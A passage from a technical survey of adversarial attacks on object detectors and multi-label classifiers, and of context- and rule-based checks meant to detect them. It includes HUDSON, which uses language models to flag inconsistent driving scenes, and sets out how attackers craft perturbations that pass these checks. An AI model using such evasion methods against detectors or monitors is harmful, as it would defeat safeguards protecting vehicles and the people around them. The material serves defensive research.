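| Appearing, COCO | 78.1% × 19.4% = 15% | 66.4% × 86.1% = 57% |

At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean images, the check flagged 9.5% of successful wrong-category attacks on Pascal VOC, so an alarm no longer helped distinguish these attacks from clean images. It flagged images with a false extra object less often than clean ones. On COCO the check was still slightly useful, flagging 24% of successful hiding attacks, compared with 10% of clean images.

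The check still made the attack less effective. ADC fooled the object detector less often than the non-adaptive attack in five of the six rows, and on Pascal VOC its fooling rate for appearing objects was 22 percentage points lower.

### Attackers with less knowledge or less room

The gray-box attacker trains a substitute copy of SCEME on different photographs of the same kind. In another test, the attacker has full knowledge but may change only the pixels inside the target object's box. The table compares how often these two attacks and the full attack succeed undetected.

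| Goal | Full knowledge, whole image | Gray-box, whole image | Full knowledge, target object only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category, VOC | 80% | 81% | 59% |
| Hiding, VOC | 86% | 74% | 79% |
| Appearing, VOC | 66% | 66% | 33% |
| Wrong category, COCO | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| Hiding, COCO | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Appearing, COCO | 57% | 52% | 39% |

Keeping the parameters secret gave the defender little protection. Among gray-box attacks that fooled the object detector, the bypass rates were within about two percentage points of the white-box rates, so profiles that pass as normal in one trained copy of SCEME also pass in another. However, the gray-box attacker still knows the design, and the test does not cover a defender who uses a different kind of context model.

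The restriction to the target object matters for anyone who attacks with stickers instead of digital changes. Yin and colleagues attribute the restricted attack's lower success to context, because it can no longer adjust the surroundings. The bypass rates only weakly support this. For attacks that aim for a wrong category on Pascal VOC, the bypass rate fell only from 90.5% to 88.7%, while the fooling rate fell from 88.6% to 66.7%. Having fewer pixels to change might explain most of the drop in the fooling rate. A non-adaptive attack with the same restriction would have separated the two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

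The figures for hiding on COCO may be unreliable. The fooling rate is 90.82% in all three columns, and separate experiments would be unlikely to give identical results.

### Tables, riders and crowded scenes

In one photograph, ADC made the object detector label a parked car as a TV monitor, and the detector also reported a table in part of the car park. In another, ADC turned a car into a bicycle, and the detector reported a person on top of it. Neither the table nor the person was specified in C*, which contained the true label for every region except the target's. Making the profiles look normal was apparently enough to produce these extra objects. Yin and colleagues show only these two cases and do not report how often extra objects appear.

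ADC succeeded less often on COCO photographs with more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the attack has to keep more objects consistent with the false one. The scoring rule may also contribute. The check flags an image if any region exceeds the threshold, so an image with more regions that could exceed it is more likely to be flagged. This would also apply to clean images, so a single threshold for the whole collection would cause disproportionately many false alarms on crowded clean scenes.

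Whether a crowded scene helps the defender depends on the attacker's goal and the check. ADC found SCEME harder to evade in crowded scenes, but SCENE-BERT was nearly useless there against an attacker who only wanted to remove an object.

### Helper objects for an unknown object detector

ADC treats agreement with the scene as a constraint, but this agreement can also help the attacker, because object detectors use the surroundings to decide what something is. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, against detectors they could not inspect. To make a detector label a TV monitor as a sofa, for instance, their attack also made it label something nearby as a potted plant, because potted plants often stand near sofas. They called such additions helper objects.

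The attack draws the helpers' labels from a table of how often each category appears with the target label in ordinary photographs. If the scene has too few objects, it adds phantom objects at typical distances and sizes. It computes the perturbation on two public object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and tries it on the victim. If that fails, it adds another helper and tries again. This takes two to six queries, and the attacker uses the victim's outputs only to decide when to stop.

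The next table shows fooling rates at a budget of 20, averaged over the six victims. None of them ran a consistency check.

| Attack | Pascal VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the target object only | 29% | 19% |
| Adds helpers with random labels and positions | 40% | 28% |
| Adds helpers that suit the target label | 46% | 30% |

Random helpers account for most of the improvement, probably in part because the attacks with helpers get several attempts. Choosing helpers that suit the target added about 5 percentage points on Pascal VOC and 2 or 3 on COCO. The advantage is small, but it means a consistent false scene was no harder to produce than an inconsistent one.

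*Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on attacks that overload object detectors with phantom objects, similarly reports that phantom cars were much easier to create than phantom boats in a photograph of a racing track, while the reverse was true in a photograph of a beach. On a plain black image, the two were equally easy. These results come from single photographs, but they suggest that the labels a context check would accept are often also the easiest for an attacker to create.

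### One attempt, with no feedback

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022), by members of the same group, removed the attacker's queries and added a consistency check to the victim. The attacker submits a single image and learns nothing about the result. The check is a co-occurrence rule, which accepts a list of objects only if every pair of labels has appeared together in some training photograph. It accepts "person, boat, water" but rejects "person, boat, stop sign" if no training photograph contains both a boat and a stop sign.

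The attacker has to find a complete set of false labels that is both acceptable and achievable. Cai and colleagues measured in advance, on their own object detector, how often PGD could turn each category a into each category b within the budget, and stored the results in a matrix M. For every object other than the target, the attack then picks the easiest label among those that can accompany the target label t:

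$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{b\,\in\,T} M(a, b), \qquad T = \{\text{labels that co-occur with } t\}$$

This rule compares each new label with the target but not with the other new labels, so a plan can still contain a pair that the check rejects. An attacker who also compared the new labels with each other could probably do somewhat better.

Cai and colleagues tested the attack on 500 photographs from Pascal VOC with two to six objects each. The figures are success rates, and an attempt counts as successful only if it also passes the check. The "same" columns are for a victim that uses Faster R-CNN, the same object detector as the attacker, and the "other" columns give the range across three other detectors.

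| Attack | ε = 10, same | ε = 10, other | ε = 30, same | ε = 30, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 30% | 14–18% | 35% | 27–31% |
| Changes the target object only | 48% | 14–20% | 66% | 34–38% |
| Acceptable labels, chosen at random | 65% | 21–24% | 92% | 46–57% |
| Acceptable labels, easiest first | 71% | 23–28% | 93% | 49–57% |

The paper mainly compares the zero-query attack with random labels, which makes the attack look especially strong because random labels usually contradict each other. An attacker who ignores the check would change only the target, and this already worked on 66% of the photographs at ε = 30 when the object detector was the same, so the co-occurrence rule was a weak defence. Planning still raised success to 93% on the same object detector, and from roughly 36% to 53% on the others. An attacker with feedback needed two or three attempts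 to do as well against the other object detectors.

The attacker in this experiment knows the victim's co-occurrence table exactly, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is rarely realistic. But an attacker can easily get a good approximation. In their earlier paper, the tables for Pascal VOC and COCO had an average correlation of 0.90 across the 20 categories the datasets share. None of these experiments tested the zero-query attack on SCEME or SCENE-BERT, which use more than pairs of labels.

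### Language models as judges of a driving scene

Large language models already know a great deal about which things belong where. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, used this in a system called HUDSON. It turns the object list of a self-driving car into a written description covering several moments in time, together with the weather, the type of road and the speed of each object. A language model then looks for three kinds of inconsistency:

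- contextual, such as a 100 km/h sign in a school zone
- spatial, such as a pedestrian moving at 70 km/h
- temporal, such as a stop sign that turns into a speed limit sign between two frames

In a driving simulator, OpenAI's GPT-4 flagged 83% of 3,300 attacked scenes and 7 of 100 clean ones. Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-1.1-7B, flagged 64% and 74% of the attacked scenes. Without instructions to look for inconsistencies, GPT-4 flagged none.

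GPT-4 caught every hiding attack, the kind that SCENE-BERT handled worst. Each test began with four clean frames, so GPT-4 could notice that the object had vanished. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot interfere until the system has started and gathered clean frames, and they found that detection worsened with fewer of them. If the attack hides a stop sign from the moment it comes into view, the system has no earlier sighting to compare against. Overall, about half of the detections relied on changes over time and only a quarter on whether an object suited its surroundings.

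Small movements were harder to detect. GPT-4 detected only 25% of attacks that shifted a pedestrian's box into the car's path. It flagged 90% of false stop signs, but the car avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13% of those cases because GPT-4's responses favoured caution. A response took 11.8 seconds on average, far too long for a moving car, although newer models would presumably be faster and more accurate.

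Song and colleagues did not test an attack designed to pass the check. They point out that the attacker can only change values in the description, such as an object's label, position or speed. This blocks attempts to give the language model new instructions, but an attacker could still choose believable values, for instance by moving a box a little in each frame.

Other recent attacks use context but were not tested against a consistency check. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) covers attacks that alter one object to disrupt the detection of another, which hides the attacker's aim. They worked to varying degrees on five object detectors. A check that searches for the manipulated region, as SCEME does, might then flag the wrong object. *MAGIC* (2024) describes a team of language-model agents that designs printed patches to suit the scene in front of the camera, but this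 does not guarantee that the detected objects make sense together.

### Would better context models restore the defence?

Yin and colleagues concluded from ADC that robust checks may need better context models, and Cai and colleagues recommend more sophisticated models and constantly updated training data. There is some support for this. SCEME and SCENE-BERT detected non-adaptive attacks much better than plain co-occurrence did in Li and colleagues' tests, where the AUC of co-occurrence for wrong categories was between 0.55 and 0.81. SCENE-BERT also did better with the positions of objects than without them. A more detailed model of scenes leaves the attacker fewer false labels that fit the context.

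However, SCEME was already the richest of these models, and an attack evaded it by devoting one round to doing so. This worked because the attacker could compute how to change a profile to make it look normal, which would also be possible with a more accurate neural network. A language model that checks a written description is harder to attack using gradients, but the attacker may not need them. It would be enough to search offline for a believable description and then aim an ordinary targeted attack at it, much as the zero-query attack does with its table of label pairs.

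Even a perfect model of scenes would accept a false but plausible list of objects, such as one that leaves out a pedestrian on a street. Detecting that error requires evidence of the pedestrian from the image itself, earlier frames or another sensor.

Stricter models would also flag more scenes that are unusual but real. Five of GPT-4's seven false alarms in the HUDSON test were for roads with no other objects around the car, which the model considered unrealistic. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, offers a way to study this systematically. It places objects on backgrounds that suit them to different degrees and measures the fit with normalised pointwise mutual information:

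$$\text{NPMI}(o, b) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(o, b)}{p(o)\,p(b)}}{-\ln p(o, b)}$$

Here p(o) is the share of images with object o, p(b) the share with background b, and p(o, b) the share with both. The NPMI is 1 if the two only occur together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they occur together less often than they would by chance. If 1% of photographs show a boat, 5% show open water and 0.8% show both, the NPMI is 0.57. The benchmark tests object detectors, but a designer could run a context check on the same images and measure how quickly false alarms rise as objects fit their backgrounds less well. For example, a boat on a trailer at a stop sign is rare, and a check that has learned to reject that combination will raise a false alarm whenever it sees a real one.

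## Rules about labels as a detector, from 2020

A context check can wrongly flag an unusual but real scene, whereas a rule such as "every bicycle is a vehicle" holds in every scene. If a classifier reports both specific and general labels, a defender can test its output against many such rules without first learning what scenes look like. The early attacks on multi-label classifiers ignored these rules, so defenders could look for outputs that broke them.

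### Changing one label and holding the rest

Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, let the attacker sort the labels into a set A to flip, a set B to keep and a remainder that may change freely. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation r that does this:

$$\text{minimise}\ \lVert r\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_a(x+r) = -y_a\ \text{ for } a \in A, \qquad h_b(x+r) = y_b\ \text{ for } b \in B$$

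Here h is +1 if the classifier reports the label and −1 if it doesn't, and y is the correct value. These yes-or-no conditions have no useful gradient, so one of the attacks replaces each with a penalty that grows as the label's score moves further onto the wrong side of its threshold.

The aim of this attack on Pascal VOC photographs was to switch off the label "person" and keep the other 19 labels unchanged. It succeeded on 93 of 100 images and changed only 0.3% of the labels that were supposed to stay the same. Pixel values changed by only about 1.6 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. Flipping all 20 labels at once was harder. The attack failed to flip 55% of the labels on the 2007 photographs, but only 5% on the 2012 photographs.

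The 20 labels include "bicycle" and "person" but no general label such as "vehicle", so no label implied another and the attack could not break a rule of that kind. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, took two attacks from this work and ran them on label sets that do include general labels. With Ω for the labels to flip, Ω̄ for all the others and L for the classification loss, the attacks are

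$$\text{unconstrained:}\quad \min_{\lVert e\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} -L(x+e,\,\Omega)$$

$$\text{others held:}\quad \min_{\lVert e\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} -L(x+e,\,\Omega) + L(x+e,\,\bar{\Omega})$$

The unconstrained attack left the cyclist's photograph labelled as containing a vehicle, but no particular kind of vehicle. This contradiction remained at budgets below 0.175. From 0.125, the attack also accidentally removed the label "person" but left the more general label "organism", which created a second contradiction. At 0.225 both contradictions had disappeared, because the attack had changed the general labels as well.

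Holding the other labels fixed protects "person", but it also keeps "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" on, which guarantees the first contradiction. The two terms of the loss also conflict. Labels that often occur together depend on similar features, so lowering the score for "bicycle" tends to lower the score for "wheeled vehicle" too, while the second term acts to raise it again. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that the gradients of the two terms often point in nearly opposite directions, and that the problem gets worse as the number of labels grows.

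### Turning rules into penalties

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, a paper they first released in 2020, used logical rules to detect attacks. A classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, so a rule needs a version that works with degrees of truth. For "if v and z, then u", they used the penalty

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = f_v(x)\, f_z(x)\, \left(1 - f_u(x)\right)$$

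where f is the score for each label. The penalty is high only if the classifier is confident of v and z and doubts u. One of their rules says that a white, hoofed animal with black stripes is a zebra. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for black stripes, 0.9 for hoofed, 0.8 for white and 0.95 for zebra. The penalty is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.03. If an attack turns the zebra into a tiger and its score drops to 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.58.

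The check computes φ(x), a weighted sum of the penalties for all the rules, and rejects the image if φ(x) exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues chose the threshold so that the check rejected about 10% of the validation images. They also added φ to the ordinary training loss, which let the classifier learn from unlabelled images, since the rules apply to any image.

An output with no labels satisfies every if-then rule, because none of the conditions hold. Melacci and colleagues therefore added a rule that at least one label must be present, whose penalty is the product of (1 − f) over the labels. This works only if every image contains something from the vocabulary.

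They used three collections of images:

- **ANIMALS** has seven species and 26 other labels, such as "hoofs" and "lays eggs". The rules link these features to the species.
- **CIFAR-100** has 100 specific labels in 20 groups. The rules say which label belongs to which group.
- **PASCAL-Part** has 20 objects and 44 parts. One rule says that a handlebar belongs to a bicycle or a motorbike.

### The attacker who knows the rules

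Melacci and colleagues also designed an attack on their own check. It looks for an altered image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \max\left(l_p(x'), -\kappa\right) - \min\left(l_n(x'), \kappa\right) + \alpha\,\varphi(x') \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert x - x'\rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

l_p is the raw score of the correct label that the classifier is least sure of, and l_n is the raw score of the wrong label closest to being reported. The attack lowers l_p and raises l_n. The limit κ stops it from pushing one label further than necessary, so it can move on to another. The last term is the check's own penalty. In one example, the attack changed the label from albatross to ostrich. The penalty first jumped above the threshold, and then the attack lowered it until the check accepted the image.

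The next table gives the share of images that counted as correct for a network whose last layers Melacci and colleagues retrained. The budget was 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. The "substitute" attacker ignores the rules and has access only to a similar network trained on other data. The attacker in the next column also ignores the rules but has full access to the classifier and uses APGD-CE, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

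| Classifier | Clean | Substitute, ignores rules | Full access, ignores rules | Full access, uses rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, no rules | 98.6% | 51.2% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| ANIMALS, check only | 92.7% | 88.9% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| ANIMALS, rules in training only | 99.1% | 76.7% | 51.1% | 31.7% |
| ANIMALS, rules in training and check | 93.2% | 98.3% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100, no rules | 59.4% | 48.4% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
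| CIFAR-100, check only | 57.4% | 55.1% | 37.5% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, rules in training only | 60.0% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-100, rules in training and check | 56.7% | 60.2% | 37.8% | 37.6% |

The scoring somewhat overstates how well the check works, because it counts a rejected image as correct if the image carries an attack and as wrong if it is clean. This is why one CIFAR-100 classifier with the check scored higher under a weak attack (66%) than on clean images (57%).

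Melacci and colleagues conclude that the rules help "especially if such constraints are not known to the attacker". Their table gives little support for this. They mainly compare the substitute attacker with the one who uses the rules, but these attackers also differ in their access to the classifier. When the defence used the rules in both ways on ANIMALS, full access alone lowered the score from 98.3% to 66.6%, and an attack that also used the rules lowered it only to 60.7%. When the defence used only the check, the attack that ignored the rules did slightly better than the one that used them. The two attacks search differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but keeping the classifier secret seems to have mattered much more than keeping the rules secret. The animal rules would also be hard to keep secret, because they come from a published benchmark.

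Melacci and colleagues found that APGD-CE could evade the rules without any information about them, because it made the classifier very confident in the wrong species and the other labels then changed to match. Two other attacks with full access, one of which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, left contradictions in nearly every case, and the score stayed at 97% or higher. A high-confidence attack had also defeated the nearest-neighbour detector that Athalye and colleagues examined.

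The 60.7% is probably too favourable to the defence. The attack that uses the rules ran for only 50 steps, and even on the undefended ANIMALS classifier it left 25.6% of images correct, while the best attack in the same test left 12.9%. Sotgiu, a co-author of the paper, writes in a doctoral thesis that an evaluation should show when a defence fails. Melacci and colleagues report only that their attack always evades this check with a large enough budget.

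The paper also compares the check with a detector that uses no rules and rejects images whose inner features are far from those of the training images. On ANIMALS, for the network trained without rules, this detector scored 37% and 38% against the two attackers with full access, nearly the same as the rule check. But it scored 98.6% on clean images, compared with 92.7% for the rule check. Rules did better when they were also used in training.

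### Why the group rules caught so little

On CIFAR-100 the check added only 2 percentage points against the attack that used the rules, or 6 if training had used the rules too. Melacci and colleagues examined the outputs and found that an attack often switched on a wrong label together with its group. For example, an attack that changes "trout" to "tulip" also changes "fish" to "flowers", which breaks no rule. They call such labels strongly paired. The classifier's outputs satisfy the rules just as well on attacked images as on ordinary ones, so the penalty can't separate the two.

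On ANIMALS, a false species label had to agree with many features at once, such as hoofs, stripes and neck. An attack has more chances to break a rule when more rules cover the same object. When Melacci and colleagues removed all the rules about mammals and birds, the check still helped against the substitute attacker, but less than with the full set. The number of rules made no clear difference against the attacker who knew them.

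Mistakes in the rules did limited damage. The researchers altered four rules, added four false ones or loosened four conclusions, for instance from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger". Loosening the conclusions did the most harm, but the check still improved the results in all three cases, because it adds up many penalties and the correct rules outweigh the wrong ones.

### Checking a tree of labels

In their 2022 paper, Mahmood and Elhamifar used a yes-or-no check instead of a score. They arranged the labels in a tree. The tree for NUS-WIDE, a larger collection of photographs than Pascal VOC, has 116 labels. The global check covers the whole tree for contradictions, while the local check covers only the part around the attacked label. A defender doesn't know which label was attacked, so they would have to run the local check around every label, which amounts to the global check. The local figures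 are still useful because they show where the contradictions arose.

The attacks targeted one randomly chosen label per image, with a budget of 0.004, on three classifiers. ML-GCN learns how labels relate, while binary relevance treats each label separately. The third classifier uses a loss designed for labels that are rarely present. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the check flagged.

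| Classifier and images | Unconstrained, local check | Unconstrained, global check | Others held, either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC | 37.3% | 71.9% | 94.9% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 44.1% | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Asymmetric loss, VOC | 12.9% | 36.9% | 91.5% |
| Asymmetric loss, NUS-WIDE | 24.8% | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Binary relevance, VOC | 12.9% | 42.6% | 91.9% |
| Binary relevance, NUS-WIDE | 27.4% | 79.5% | 85.8% |

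The high figures for ML-GCN are not typical. On the other two classifiers, the global check missed more than half of the successful unconstrained attacks on VOC, even though these attacks were not designed to avoid it. The local check found no contradiction near the target in 87% of these attacks, which suggests that they had usually switched off the target's parent labels too. Most of the contradictions the global check found were elsewhere in the tree, where the attack had changed labels by accident. In one photograph, an attack on "boat" also switched off "person" but left "organism" on. The check caught more attacks on NUS-WIDE because it has more labels that an attack can disturb.

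Keeping the other labels fixed prevents such accidents and leaves the contradiction next to the target label, where both checks detect it. The 5% to 16% that escaped detection were probably mostly images in which another label still justified the parent label. For example, if the image also contains a motorcycle, "wheeled vehicle" is still correct after "bicycle" disappears.

All these figures are for attackers who ignore the tree, not for those who also flip the related labels.

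### One rule stated twice, and one left out

Mahmood and Elhamifar define a consistent output by two conditions. If a parent label is present, at least one of its children must be present, and if all the children are absent, the parent must be absent. The two conditions are equivalent, because each forbids only a parent without any child.

Neither condition rules out a child label without its parent. But the 2022 paper gives "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle" as a possible sign of an attack, and the 2024 paper, which repeats the two conditions, gives "car" without "vehicle" as another. *JMA* (2024), a paper on a different attack on multi-label classifiers, also treats "car" without "vehicle" as inconsistent. The rules that Melacci and colleagues wrote for CIFAR-100 cover both directions: every trout is a fish, and every fish is one of the five kinds in the vocabulary.

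| Parent | Children | Rule as stated | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | at least one present | passes | passes |
| present | all absent | flags | passes |
| absent | at least one present | passes | flags |
| absent | all absent | passes | passes |

The difference matters for attacks on general labels. If an attacker switches off "vehicle" at the top of the tree and leaves every label below it unchanged, the output has a bicycle and a wheeled vehicle but no vehicle, and it still satisfies the stated rule. In the experiments, the target could be any label that was present, including the general ones, so a check that used only the stated rule would have missed every attack on a top label. Detection rates of up to 95% suggest that the experiments tested both directions. Mahmood and Elhamifar's procedure for building consistent attacks also switches off the children of a target, which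 the stated rule would not require.

An attacker can satisfy both rules by swapping sibling labels. If "bicycle" is turned off and "motorcycle" is turned on, their parent label still has a child that is on. The tree also contains fewer links than WordNet, the dictionary it comes from, because Mahmood and Elhamifar kept only one parent for each label. For example, WordNet lists a dog as both a canine and a domestic animal, but a tree can use only one of these facts to catch a false "dog" label.

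### Incomplete vocabularies

The rule that the papers leave out is safer than the one they state, because it holds even when the vocabulary is incomplete. Every bicycle is a vehicle, even if the vocabulary omits other vehicles. The stated rule is true only if the list of children is complete. Suppose the only children of "wheeled vehicle" are "bicycle" and "motor vehicle", and the camera sees a horse-drawn cart. The correct output is "wheeled vehicle" with no child, so the check raises a false alarm.

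A cautious defender who therefore drops the stated rule, and keeps only the one that is true by definition, will miss attacks that hide specific objects. Adding a false "bicycle" label to an empty street leaves a child label without its parent, which the remaining rule flags. But removing the label from a real bicycle leaves a parent without a child, and only the stated rule flags that.

A defender could keep the risky rule by adding a child label called "other wheeled vehicle". The classifier would then have to recognise every wheeled vehicle that the vocabulary doesn't name, and an attacker who removes the "bicycle" label could switch on "other wheeled vehicle" to give the parent label the child it needs.

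### Honest mistakes

A correct rule can still raise false alarms if the classifier makes ordinary errors. Mahmood and Elhamifar report no false alarm rate on clean images, but their results give some indirect evidence. An attack that holds the other labels fixed should preserve any existing contradiction. If the classifiers had often contradicted themselves on clean photographs, the global check would have flagged some of these attacks that the local check missed. The two checks had identical rates in all six tests, so the clean outputs may have been almost free of contradictions away from the target. Alternatively, the tests may have left out images with contradictory outputs, or the attack may have removed the contradictions by pulling the other labels towards their correct values.

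Results from driving are much worse. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 logical requirements to a collection of road videos with 41 labels for road users, their actions and their locations. One requirement is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), a thesis that covers the same work, six leading models broke the requirements more than 90% of the time. Nobody had attacked the videos, so a check that raised an alarm at every violation would be useless here.

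The number of rules explains part of this. If a model broke each of 243 rules 1% of the time, independently, it would break at least one of them 91% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁴³). Adding rules helps to catch attacks, as it did on ANIMALS, but it also makes the model more likely to break a rule when there is no attack.

Sources disagree about whether the correct labels obey the rules. The thesis reports that every requirement held for every labelled box, but *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) reports that the training data broke some of them, for instance by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing. If so, a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would still set off the check.

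The scoring method of Melacci and colleagues handles ordinary mistakes on clean images better, because the defender can set the threshold above the penalties that clean images usually get. Training with the rules lowers those penalties. For the network in the table above, the average penalty on clean images fell from 0.38 to 0.09 on ANIMALS and from 0.96 to 0.44 on CIFAR-100. But on PASCAL-Part, where small parts are hard to recognise, the check worked better on classifiers trained without the rules.

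### Forcing the output to obey

Giunchiglia and colleagues used the requirements to build models whose outputs are guaranteed to satisfy them, and these models also performed better. The guarantee prevents the false alarms caused by contradictions that occur without an attack. But it also prevents the contradictions an attack would have caused, so a check on the final output can never raise an alarm.

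An enforced rule can also spread an attack. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2019) uses a small constructed example to show that fooling one network in a system with logical constraints can corrupt the system's other conclusions, even if the constraints are correct. In the street scene, suppose the system must keep "vehicle" and "bicycle" in agreement. An attack that fools only the bicycle classifier might then remove "vehicle" as well, so the system itself would produce the consistent false output the attacker needs.

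A defender who wants both benefits can run the check on the raw scores and correct them afterwards. The check can then still detect the contradictions that the correction would remove, but it can also flag unattacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

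## Attacks that keep the labels consistent, from 2022

An attacker can avoid contradictions by working out beforehand which labels have to change together. Mahmood and Elhamifar published an attack of this kind in 2022, and in 2024 they changed its search for the perturbation so that it would work with thousands of labels. In both versions, the first stage uses the label tree and the classifier's output on the original image to list the labels that must be switched off. The second stage searches for a perturbation that switches off those labels and leaves the others unchanged.

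### Which labels have to change together

Mahmood and Elhamifar call this list the consistent target set. It contains the label the attacker wants to remove and every other label that has to go with it if the output is to obey the hierarchy. In a tree, the search works like this:

1. Add every reported label below the target to the list.
2. Go up to the target's parent and count its reported children. The target itself counts, but labels already on the list do not.
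3. If the count is below two, add the parent to the list and examine the next parent up in the same way.
4. If the count is two or more, keep the parent and stop.

For example, a small tree might have "vehicle" at the top, "wheeled vehicle" below it, and "bicycle" and "car" below that. The attacker wants to remove the label "bicycle" from two photographs. One shows a bicycle and no other vehicle, and the other shows a bicycle and a car.

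| | Bicycle only | Bicycle and car |
|---|---|---|
| Reported labels below "bicycle" | none | none |
| Children counted for "wheeled vehicle" | bicycle (1) | bicycle, car (2) |
| Decision | remove, go on to "vehicle" | keep, stop |
| Children counted for "vehicle" | none left (0) | not examined |
| Decision | remove | keep |
| Labels to switch off | bicycle, wheeled vehicle, vehicle | bicycle |

In the first photograph, the attack must remove the label "vehicle", because no more specific label under it would remain to justify it. In the second, the attack must keep "vehicle", because the classifier still reports a car. The car therefore makes the attack simpler, since only one label has to change instead of three.

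The real tree for Pascal VOC is taller, with "conveyance" above "vehicle" and "instrumentality" (WordNet's term for objects that serve some purpose) above that. If a bicycle is the only such object in a photograph, removing it means switching off five labels.

The procedure as printed can fail in taller trees. Suppose a photograph shows a person and a dog, and the attacker wants to remove "dog". The search correctly adds "carnivore", "placental" and "vertebrate" to the list of labels to remove. It then reaches "organism", whose reported children are "vertebrate" and "person". Since "vertebrate" is already on the list, the search counts only "person", which is below the threshold of two, so it removes "organism" as well. The output is now inconsistent because it contains "person" without its parent, "organism". A threshold of two is right for the first parent, where the count still includes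 the target, but further up it should be one. The check flagged none of the outputs from the full attack in 2022, so either the code handles this case correctly or the check ignored children without a parent.

The search also covers only the removal of labels, because it follows only those that the classifier already reports. Extending it to add labels would be easy, because every label above the new one has to be switched on too. To add a false "bicycle", for example, an attacker would also have to switch on "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle".

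### Two ingredients of the 2022 attack

The 2022 paper tests two versions of the attack, both using PGD. One raises the loss on the enlarged set of labels and ignores the rest. The full version adds a term that holds all other labels at their original values. The table compares both versions with the two simpler attacks, which target one label without using the tree. It gives undetected success rates against the check of the whole tree, with a budget of 0.004, or about one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

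| Classifier and images | One label | One label, others held | Enlarged set | Enlarged set, others held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC | 28.1% | 5.1% | 55.0% | 100% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 4.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 99.6% |
| Asymmetric loss, VOC | 54.4% | 7.4% | 59.9% | 93.3% |
| Asymmetric loss, NUS-WIDE | 40.9% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 98.2% |
| Binary relevance, VOC | 57.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 94.1% |
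| Binary relevance, NUS-WIDE | 20.5% | 13.8% | 36.3% | 99.1% |

The full attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of the VOC images, and the check flagged none of the successes. The attack failed only on images where the perturbation did not change the target label.

For binary relevance on VOC, enlarging the set without the second term slightly lowered the undetected success rate, from 57.2% to 54.5%. Most contradictions on this classifier came from accidental changes elsewhere in the tree, so the attack also had to keep unrelated labels unchanged.

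The fooling rate also depended on which labels the attack had to hold fixed. On VOC with the asymmetric-loss classifier, it was 87.4% when the attack had to keep the parent labels on and 93.3% when it could remove them. The scores of linked labels tend to fall together, so the consistency rules here required a change that the classifier already tended to make.

### Holding the other labels still with a projection

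Adding two losses together works less well as the vocabulary grows, because the term for the other labels then covers thousands of them and can overwhelm the term for the targets. It also wastes effort, since it rewards the attack for making the other predictions more confident than they were. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore replaced the second term with a constraint in 2024. With Ψ for the consistent target set and Ψ̄ for all other labels, the new problem is

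$$\min_{e}\ -L(x+e,\,\Psi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x+e,\,\bar\Psi) = L(x,\,\bar\Psi), \qquad \lVert e\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The loss on the other labels now only has to stay where it was. An exact equality is hard to enforce, but the perturbation e is small, so a straight-line approximation is reasonable:

$$L(x+e,\,\bar\Psi) \approx L(x,\,\bar\Psi) + g^\top e, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,\,\bar\Psi)$$

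The two sides of the constraint are then equal when gᵀe = 0, which means that the perturbation must be at a right angle to g. The matrix P removes from any vector the part that points along g:

$$P = I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}, \qquad g^\top P = g^\top - \frac{(g^\top g)\,g^\top}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2} = 0$$

Without the constraint, the best small step under the L∞ norm is the sign of the target gradient, as in PGD. Call that gradient u and its sign vector ν. The attack projects ν and rescales the result so that its largest entry equals ε:

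$$e = \varepsilon\,\frac{P\nu}{\lVert P\nu\rVert_\infty}, \qquad \nu = \mathrm{sgn}(u), \qquad u = \nabla_x L(x,\,\Psi)$$

An example with a two-pixel picture shows the effect. Let u = (2, 2), so brightening either pixel raises the loss on the targets. Let g = (3, 1), so the same changes also raise the loss on the other labels. With ε = 1, ν is (1, 1), gᵀν is 4 and the squared length of g is 10. The projection gives (1, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 1) = (−0.2, 0.6), and dividing by 0.6 gives (−0.33, 1). The next table compares this step with two others.

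| Step | Change to the pixels | Loss on targets | Loss on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | (1, 1) | +4 | +4 |
| Sum of the two losses | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
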